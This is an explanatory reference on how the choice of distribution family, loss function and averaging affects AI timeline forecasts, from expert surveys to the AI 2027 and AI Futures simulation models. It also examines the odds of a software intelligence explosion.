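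An analyst could report the raw answers without fitting curves, but only within one version of the question. Combining the two versions requires a probability for every year. So does comparing editions of the survey, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each one.

The gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can match any two of the three points but usually not the third. If someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years and 50% within 20, the only gamma that fits both reaches 90% at about 52.5 years (calculated here). That is close if the person's own answer for 90% was 50 years, but far off if it was 200. Respondents never saw their fitted curves, so they had no chance to object to them, as experts in a Sheffield workshop do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* adopted the same least-squares gamma fit.

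### A 90% that became 99.98%

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) ranks the gamma fits to the 2023 data by quality. The median fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. Some of these curves passed exactly through two of the respondent's points and missed the third completely. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit raised the odds from 9:1 to roughly 7,000:1, which Adamczewski reports as an odds ratio of 777.

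Among the poor fits he examined, the worst point was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. He blames the loss function, the formula that scores how badly a curve misses. Grace and colleagues minimised squared error, as the Sheffield software does. He recommends the log loss instead, which for stated probabilities $p_i$ and fitted probabilities $\hat p_i$ is

$$L_{\log}=-\sum_i\left[p_i\ln\hat p_i+(1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\right].$$

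Squared error treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of belief than moving from 50% to 55%. Because a fitted probability can't exceed 100%, overshooting a stated 90% adds at most $0.1^2=0.01$ to the total error, while a miss at the 50% point can add up to 0.25. When the three points conflict, the curve with the smallest total error therefore often fits one of the outer points poorly.

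Unlike squared error, log loss has no cap, because $\ln(1-\hat p_i)$ falls without limit as the fitted probability approaches 100%. Squared error penalizes fitting a 90% answer as 99.98% about as much as fitting a 50% answer as 60%. Log loss penalizes the first error about 26 times as much as the second, after subtracting the loss of a perfect fit from each (calculated here). When Adamczewski refitted the gamma distributions with log loss, the extreme misses disappeared.

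He also replaced the gamma with his own curves, which interpolate between the three points and match them all exactly, much as quantile-parameterized distributions do. He tried the Weibull and the generalised gamma too. The generalised gamma has a third free parameter but, as far as he could tell, still can't fit every set of three points.

### What moved the dates

Adamczewski ran many variations, and neither the distribution family nor the loss function made much difference to the aggregate forecast. Changing the loss function had hardly any effect, the interpolating curves had barely more, and the Weibull and generalised gamma had little under either loss function. The result is easier to believe because Adamczewski developed the interpolating curves himself and they are proprietary, so he had some reason to hope they would matter.

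The table gives the years in which the aggregate reaches 20%, 50% and 80% in three of his analyses.

| Question | Curve | Averaging | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Interpolating | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows differ only in the question asked. One group forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, or soon after it. The forecasts are 63 years apart at the 50% mark (69 in the version Grace and colleagues published, which gives 2116 for occupations) and more than seven centuries apart at the 80% mark.

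Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups gave different dates. The occupations group first considered four specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who cite the survey often choose which date to report. Adamczewski found seven articles that quoted either result, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

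The forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. For all tasks, the aggregate reached 50% after 17 years among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years among people who were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they couldn't tell which was more accurate.

The third row of the table changes the question, the curve and the averaging, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one. Adamczewski's separate comparisons use the gamma throughout and show the effect of the averaging. The median gives later dates than the mean at the low end and earlier dates at the high end, so the aggregate looks more confident. If five people put the chance of arrival by some year at 1%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 31% and the median is 5%. Real opinion is about as divided.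 In the combined analysis, the middle half of the individual curves gave anything from a 1% to 60% chance of arrival by 2048.

He rates the numerical impact of switching to the median as high but has very low confidence that the switch is an improvement. He has high confidence that the interpolating curves are an improvement and rates their impact as minimal.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about when AI might have experiences of its own, has a similar pattern. The AI researchers' fitted curves gave a mean probability of 23% by 2030 but a median of 10%. By 2050, both were about 50%. The question format also mattered, though its effect was in the opposite direction for early dates. For 2030, the mean was 30% among researchers given fixed dates and 15% among those given fixed probabilities.

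### Why the family mattered so little

Adamczewski suggests that the distribution family has little effect because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, since some fitting errors were clearly biased in one direction. The rest of the explanation is this reference's own.

Survey forecasts differ from an expert's 90% interval mainly because they include a middle answer, so the choice of family has little effect on the median. In the fixed-probabilities version of the all-tasks question, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma distribution fitted to those three points by least squares comes within one percentage point of each probability, and a lognormal within four. The fitted medians are about 20 and 19 years, respectively (calculated here).

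Averaging probabilities also gives little weight to the worst misfits. A change from 90% to 99.98% is an odds ratio of 777 but only ten percentage points. If 15% of respondents had errors that size, all in the same direction, the mean would move by 1.5 points. Adamczewski found, very informally, that the mean of probabilities behaves here as a more tail-sensitive average would if it ignored everything below 10% and above 90%, which is where the gamma fits are inaccurate.

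The third reason is that forecasters disagree with each other. When some expect a milestone in 7 years and others in 50, most of the width of the aggregate forecast comes from the differences between their forecasts, and the exact shape of each person's curve adds little.

### Where it would matter

The choice of family matters much more for probabilities outside the range of the answers. When both curves are fitted to 5, 20 and 50 years, the chance of arrival within one year is 0.9% under the gamma and 0.04% under the lognormal. The chance of a wait beyond 100 years is 0.6% under the gamma and 2.8% under the lognormal (calculated here). Using the survey to estimate the chance of a very early arrival, for emergency planning, for example, would therefore mean relying on the choice of family.

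The occupations question depends more on the fitted curve, because many people's answers stay below 50%. In the fixed-years version, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. If a person gave the last two of those answers, the choice of curve determines when their estimated chance reaches 50%. A Weibull curve through both points puts it at 142 years, a gamma at about 160 and a lognormal at about 229.

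Even so, the three curves give similar probabilities for 2116, 93 years after the survey (28%, 26% and 22%, all calculated here). An average taken year by year therefore shifts only slightly with the choice of curve, although the dates implied for that one person differ by almost a century. The 80% date of 2843 is less reliable because it is some 770 years beyond the last date that anyone in the fixed-years group considered.

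The averaging method can also remove the protection. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies $n$ people's odds together and takes the $n$th root. This gives extreme forecasts more influence. If 15% of respondents had their odds inflated by a factor of 777, the combined odds would rise by a factor of $777^{0.15}$, or 2.7, enough to turn 90% into 96% (calculated here). Adamczewski couldn't use this method because so many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in any given year, and many respondents had typed 0% or 100%.

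*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, took the median of the fitted parameters instead of averaging the curves. The aggregate is therefore a single curve from the chosen family, so it has that family's tails. An average of many different curves may not.

Averaging the years does not give a useful forecast, whichever distribution family is used. In the fixed-probabilities version of the occupations question, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

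### Newer surveys

The 2024 survey, the newest edition with published results, has superseded the 2023 dates. AI Impacts presents it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title also includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". The questions have stayed almost identical from one edition to the next, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the 2024 respondents again gave three points each and the analyst again needed curves to combine them. AI Impacts planned to analyse later editions with Adamczewski's open-source code, which makes it easy to change the family, the loss function and the averaging.

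Even recent expert forecasts may put AI dates too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its pace. They still did better than the public and than superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. A better curve or a different average won't correct the result when most respondents err in the same direction.

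The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead fixes the date in many of its questions and asks for a probability. The three-year project follows the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) through monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the experts' lower and upper quartiles were 30% and 81%.

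An analyst can publish quartiles like these without fitting a curve, but will then have no forecast for 2035. The panel's report has an appendix on estimating pooled distributions.

The closest the panel's results come to a single date for advanced AI is a set of scenarios for 2030. *Introducing LEAP* gave the average expert's chance of "rapid" progress as 23% and of slow progress as 28%. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

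An expert might answer 23% because they felt sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", which would leave almost no chance of "rapid" being the majority verdict. Another might answer 23% because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would choose "rapid". Their answers would be identical, so no curve fitted to them could show which belief each expert held.

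## How much do simulated dates for advanced AI depend on lognormal inputs?

Some forecasters estimate the steps toward advanced AI, such as how quickly AI systems' abilities double or how long a remaining obstacle will take, instead of asking anyone for a date. They then combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The best-known model of this kind, built in 2025 to support a scenario about superhuman AI, treats almost every input as lognormal. Symmetric distributions would make some of those inputs far larger. But the simulated date depends more on whether progress accelerates, and the large revisions since then have come from new equations and new evidence.

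### Earlier models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train something like the human brain, and forecast when developers would have that much. Its median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025). Such requirements are uncertain by many powers of ten, which practically rules out a normal distribution. If a 90% interval runs from $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ operations, a normal distribution fitted to it has a median of $5\times10^{39}$ and puts less than 1% of its probability between $10^{30}$ and $10^{38}$, while a lognormal has a median of $10^{35}$ (calculated here).

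Tom Davidson's takeoff model also starts from a computing requirement, then adds the effect of AI systems automating AI research. The median requirement is about $10^{36}$ operations with 2022 algorithms, according to *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive work. Epoch AI, which coded the model, drew 10,000 samples of the inputs, then repeated the analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the requirement, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. With updated figures for computing power and algorithms, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

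Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses normal distributions for constants estimated from experiments on language models, such as one with a mean of 306 and a standard deviation of 25. It uses a lognormal for the amount of text a judge would need to read to tell an AI's work from a human expert's, which staff estimated in an internal poll. The 80% interval for that amount is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The choice of family hardly matters for the constant, because its spread is small relative to its mean. For the amount of text, the median is about 21,000 tokens with a lognormal and 112,000 with a normal (calculated here).

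### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the model behind its dates, with separate estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every research engineer it has, with each copy working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

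The first of the model's two methods extends the trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic start from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, which they treat as certain. They then estimate the horizon a superhuman coder would need and how long each doubling takes, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They add time for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtract the lead that companies' internal models have over public ones.

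The second method, which Lifland trusts more, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that each take people about eight hours. It then adds the time to cross seven gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

Both methods treat most of their inputs as lognormals with the stated 80% intervals. Lifland's versions of the two models gave these dates before and after a May 2025 update.

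| Model | Most likely year | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Gaps, April | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Gaps, May | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

Jurkovic's April medians were 2027 with both methods, and FutureSearch's was 2032 with the gaps method. The overall forecasts, which also allowed for factors outside the models, had medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

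The ranges are very lopsided, which explains how people who expected the events later could write a scenario set in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors afterwards added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A lognormal's most likely value, $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$, is lower than its median, whereas the two are equal on a normal curve. For the 90% interval of 2 to 50 years, the most likely value is 3.8 years and the median is 10 (calculated here). Skewed inputs are only one cause of the skewed dates. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, attributes the long right tail in its newer forecasts partly to the structure of the distribution and partly to slower growth in computing power and staff in later years.

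### A required horizon of 10 years or 600

Lifland's widest input is the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs on METR's tasks, which he put between 1 month and 1,200 years of working time. These tasks are tidier than real work, so he allowed that an AI might need a very long horizon on them before it could replace engineers. A lognormal fitted to this interval has a median of $\sqrt{1/12\times1200}$, or 10 years, while a normal has a median of 600 years.

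Nobody would seriously propose the normal here, since about 10% of its draws are negative. A gamma distribution avoids that problem and has a median of about 65 years (calculated here). The disagreement shrinks when the model converts horizons into dates, because a horizon 60 times as long takes only about six more doublings. If $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $H$ the required one and $T$ the doubling time, the number of doublings and the wait are

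$$n=\log_2\frac{H}{H_0},\qquad t=nT.$$

That wait assumes a constant doubling time. Lifland gave this a 45% chance, and a 45% chance that growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the wait is

$$t=T\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}.$$

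The table, calculated for this report, compares the two waits, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and a working year has 2,000 hours. It leaves out any acceleration from AI doing AI research and the adjustments for cost, speed and internal models.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (low end) | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
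| 10 years (lognormal median) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 65 years (gamma median) | 19.0 | 85 months | 39 months |
| 600 years (normal median) | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 1,200 years (high end) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

If the doubling time is constant, the median wait for advanced AI is 27 months longer with a normal distribution than with a lognormal, and 12 months longer with a gamma. If doubling times shrink, the differences are only 4 months and 2 months. The effect of the distribution family therefore depends on the growth assumption, which also has a large effect of its own. With the lognormal, shrinking doubling times halve the median wait.

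The choice of forecaster matters about as much as the most extreme choice of distribution family. Jurkovic thought a horizon of about 1.5 months would be enough, while Lifland's figure was 10 years. At a constant doubling time, AI would reach Jurkovic's horizon 28 months sooner than Lifland's (calculated here).

### Adding up the gaps

The gaps method depends more on the choice of distribution family, because it adds months directly instead of taking logarithms first. Lifland and Jurkovic simulate the time-horizon gap from other inputs. The table shows Lifland's 80% intervals for the other six gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. It also shows the median and mean of a lognormal fitted to each interval, and the interval's midpoint, which is both the median and the mean of a symmetric fit. The means and midpoints are this report's calculations.

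| Gap | 80% interval | Lognormal median | Lognormal mean | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | 0.5–18 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Working without feedback | 0.8–45 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Parallel projects | 0.5–4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Specialised skills | 0.5–6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Cost and speed | 1–48 | 6.9 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Everything else | 1–30 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Total | | 25 | 68 | 78 |

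The 25-month total is the sum of the six gaps' medians, which generally differs from the median of their sum, so it is not the model's median for crossing all six. If the gaps are independent, the median total is higher than 25 months, because one or two gaps will often be very long and the short ones can't offset them, since no gap can be shorter than zero. The median total would equal 25 months only if all six gaps rose and fell together perfectly. Lifland and Jurkovic draw the gaps with a positive correlation, on the grounds that the underlying difficulties are probably related, which brings the median total closer to 25 months than independent draws would. The gaps' means add up to the mean total whatever the correlation.

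On average, a symmetric fit makes the six gaps only about 14% longer than the lognormal fit does. The two fits' medians differ much more, which matters because headline dates are medians. FutureSearch's medians for the same six gaps add up to 62 months and Jurkovic's to 17, so here too disagreement between forecasters matters about as much as the choice of distribution family.

Lifland's notes contain a better reason for using the lognormal than convenience. For large codebases, he settled on a median of 3 months and then allowed "a factor of 6 on each side". Multiplying and dividing a guess by the same factor produces a range that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so a normal curve would misrepresent his estimate.

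For working without feedback, Lifland multiplied three uncertain numbers: 1 to 18 months, a factor of 2 to 10, and a share of 10% to 50%. Multiplying uncertain numbers is another reason to use a lognormal. The multiplication itself was less reliable, because Lifland took the result of 0.8 to 45 months from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and judged that it seemed about right. If each of the three ranges is an 80% interval of an independent lognormal, the product has an 80% interval of 0.7 to 27 months and a median of 4.2 months (calculated here), compared with a median of 6 months for a lognormal fitted to o3-mini's range.

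Lifland gave the RE-Bench date a lognormal with an 80% interval of September 2025 to January 2031. A lognormal needs a zero point, and a calendar date, unlike the gaps, doesn't have a natural one. Counting from April 2025 puts the median in October 2026, and counting from January 2025 puts it in January 2027. A normal with the same interval has its median in May 2028 wherever the count begins (calculated here). The choice of distribution for this input alone could therefore move the start of the gaps stage by well over a year.

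### The dispute over doubling times

Peter Johnson, whom Lifland credits with suggesting or inspiring every change in the May 2025 update, objected to the lognormals for doubling times. He argued that they greatly exaggerate the chance of extremely fast doublings, compared with an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance, and so make early dates look too likely. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a quantity takes to reach a fixed level if it drifts upwards with random wobbles, which makes it a natural candidate for a doubling time. With mean $\mu$ and shape $\lambda$, its density is

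$$f(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2\pi x^3}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda(x-\mu)^2}{2\mu^2x}\right).$$

As $x$ approaches zero, the exponential factor shrinks so quickly that near-instant doublings become almost impossible. A lognormal also falls to zero there, but more slowly.

Lifland asked how much this mattered, since the two curves for his doubling time looked very similar when plotted. The curves are similar for the interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The chance of a doubling in under two months is 4.2% with the lognormal and 4.1% with the matched inverse Gaussian (calculated here).

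Johnson then focused on a second input, the doubling time once AI has mastered RE-Bench, which has an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months. His test used the ratio of the curve's mean to its shape parameter, which should be small if the curve represents uncertainty about a steady growth process. The ratio is about 0.3 for the first input and 6 for the second (calculated here from the matched curves). He thought the second distribution was so stretched that the early dates came from the uncertainty itself rather than from any estimate of how fast AI was improving.

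Johnson reported that even for this input, the matched inverse Gaussian had 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.44 and 18.7 months, which is very close to the original interval. The rest of the comparison, calculated for this report, partly contradicts his first claim.

| Second doubling-time input | Lognormal | Matched inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of under 0.1 months | 0.75% | 0.03% |
| Chance of under 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
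| Chance of under 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

The lognormal gives far more probability than the inverse Gaussian to doubling times of a few days. But above about eleven days, the inverse Gaussian makes fast doublings more likely, and its median is shorter. Switching to the inverse Gaussian would produce fewer of the most extreme simulations without making early dates less likely overall.

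By the end of the exchange, Johnson objected to one very wide input, not to lognormals for doubling times in general. From the first input to the second, the mean doubling time rises from 5.4 to 8.0 months, while the median falls from 4.7 to 3.0 and the 10th percentile from 2.5 to 0.5. He thought this change was hard to justify as a forecast that progress would speed up. Lifland and Jurkovic had widened the second input's interval partly because it concerns a different mix of tasks, and said they combined their adjustments intuitively.

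At the median values of the other inputs, AI needs about five doublings to cross the time-horizon gap, which takes 2.5 months at the fast end of the interval and 90 months at the slow end (calculated here). Johnson doubted the model partly because a superhuman coder already existed or was about to exist in some simulations. He said that cutting back the fast end while keeping the median about the same would make him trust the model more, and so raise his own estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder before 2030.

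### Accelerating growth and a coding error

The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, went through the model's code and concentrated on its equations and central estimates, leaving the lognormal sampling mostly aside. The main target was the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes a fraction $\alpha$ less time than the last, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

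The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite at $t=T/\alpha$. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and $\alpha=0.1$, that happens after 45 months. Neither the starting horizon nor the required one affects that date. As titotal pointed out, an AI that began with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years would still reach it before the end of 2029. This is why the normal and lognormal medians are only four months apart in the superexponential column above.

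The original model fixed the shrinkage, $\alpha$, at 10% instead of giving it a distribution. An analyst checking only the distribution families of the uncertain inputs would therefore have missed one of the most influential numbers in the model. When Lifland later gave it a distribution, the median moved by only one month, so the shrinkage's central value mattered much more than the spread around it.

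In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary, but they found titotal's alternative less plausible. They argued for some acceleration because a system able to do a month-long project may need few new skills to do a two-month one. They acknowledged that someone who rejected that argument should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely if they accepted the rest of the model. The updated models gave a probability of roughly 25% to 40%.

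The May update shows how much other structural choices shift the median date. Taking better account of diminishing returns to research delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model and 8 months in the gaps model. Letting superexponential growth begin partway through a simulation, instead of only at the start, made the median 5 months later in the time-horizon model and 1 month earlier in the gaps model. Lifland measured each effect with 5,000 simulations, so a difference of a month or two may be noise.

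A mistake in the code also shortened the forecasts, by about nine months at the median. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would increasingly speed up algorithmic research on the way to a superhuman coder, and they interpolated between a small present speed-up and a large final one. They meant to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1. For a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5, the value halfway should have been

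$$1+0.1\times\sqrt{\frac{7.5}{0.1}}=1.87,$$

but the code interpolated the whole multiplier and got $1.1\times\sqrt{8.5/1.1}=3.06$. If algorithms account for half of progress, as the model assumed, the intended formula crosses a gap in about 65% of the time it would take at the 2024 rate, and the faulty one in 52% (calculated here). They disclosed the error in December 2025.

So an ordinary bug had about as much effect as replacing a lognormal with a gamma for the model's widest input. Checking the code is at least as good a use of a reviewer's time as arguing about the distribution family.

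### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an Automated Coder, a system that can take over all of a company's coding, will arrive, followed by a sequence of more capable systems. It measures AI capability by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Automating coding speeds up experiments, which leads to better algorithms and raises effective compute further. At first, the model used METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

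With median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon model had predicted January 2027 with superexponential growth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* attributes the five-year difference to four causes and doesn't list a change of distribution family among them. Weaker effects from early research automation account for about two years, and the coding error is part of that. Slower growth in computing power and staff, a limit on computing power for experiments, and revised parameter estimates account for about one year each.

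The old argument about acceleration also applies to the new model. Replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth, while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs fixed, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that the parameter controlling this acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

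Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its inputs have triangular distributions with absolute limits, yet its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032. That milestone isn't the same as an Automated Coder, but Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

The triangular distributions have more effect on the simpler model's confidence. One input measures how slowly automation spreads as AI improves, and runs from 1.5 to 4.2. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, slow automation delays the 99% mark to 2036 only if this input exceeds 3.6. The chance of that (calculated here) is about 10% with a triangular distribution that peaks midway, 22% with a uniform over the same limits, and 12% with a lognormal that treats the limits as a 90% interval. The lognormal allows values above 4.2,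 which the other two exclude. When a reader called the model implausibly confident about automation before 2040, Kwa agreed that his own overall view was more uncertain than the model.

### The 2026 updates

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the capability an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

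A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months},$$

which leads to May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than 4 months, while a doubling time of 3.5 months would save about 6 (calculated here). Lifland's required time horizon had covered a factor of 14,400, which left the family a lot of room to affect the median. The authors consider the required uplift much less uncertain, so its family should have correspondingly less influence.

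The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives medians for many of the inputs but doesn't name their distribution families. It does say that Halstead limited the time between an Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts, drawing the limit at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. The model also treats research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, as lognormal among human researchers, but that distribution describes differences between people rather than the modellers' uncertainty.

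The forecasters also adjusted the simulated distributions by hand. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. In December 2025, Lifland had moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, largely to allow for unknown errors in the model. The published tails therefore reflect judgement applied after the simulation, whatever distribution families the inputs had.

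| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The earliest plausible dates in the three forecasts fall within about five months of each other, but the 90th percentiles differ by up to 40 years. All the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

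Less than three months after the August distributions, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of the August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026.

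All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of reaching that milestone before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

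One method keeps the existing model and its input distributions but discards every simulated history that doesn't match METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is then February 2027. This kind of filtering can make the choice of family matter more, because the surviving simulations come from the tails of the inputs, where families differ most. For example, if new evidence ruled out every doubling time above two months, the median for the original 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months would fall from 4.7 to 1.7 months with a lognormal, and from 5.8 to 1.3 months with a normal whose negative values are discarded (calculated here). The normal would go from implying slower progress than the lognormal to implying faster progress.

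Their other methods depend less on the tails. A linear extrapolation of AI's research taste gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the parameters. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by AI company staff instead gives mid-2028, so the choice of trend changes the date by most of a year.

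## Does the estimated chance of a software intelligence explosion depend on the family?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of computer hardware. In the usual model, this happens only if the returns to research effort are above 1. One published 90% interval for these returns runs from 0.727 to 2.094. The chance that they exceed 1 is 74% with a lognormal fit and 84% with a normal fit. This difference is moderate, and other choices in the same calculation can change the estimate much more.

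### How automated research feeds back on itself

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, borrow a growth equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. The equation then becomes

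$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\lambda-\beta=\beta(r-1),\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the returns to research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is $cA^{\varepsilon}$, so if $r$ is above 1, the rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if $r$ is below 1, growth slows down.

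Chan and colleagues use central values of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, which put $r$ at about 1.39. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation also gives infinite software quality at a finite date, which Chan and colleagues treat as a failure of the model. Physical limits must eventually push $r$ below 1, and some research steps have to happen in sequence.

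### Where the interval comes from

The interval of 0.727 to 2.094 is a statistical estimate of $r$ for computer vision, not an interval stated by an expert. Chan and colleagues took it from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which also estimated $r$ for reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field to represent research effort, and compared the growth in that number with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved.

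The method is Bayesian, meaning that the analyst starts with a prior distribution for the unknown numbers and updates it with data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) developed the method and obtained an interval of 0.821 to 2.420 for computer vision. A lognormal fitted to that older interval gives an 85% chance that $r$ exceeds 1, compared with 74% for the newer interval (calculated here), so re-estimating the interval changed the probability about as much as changing the family does.

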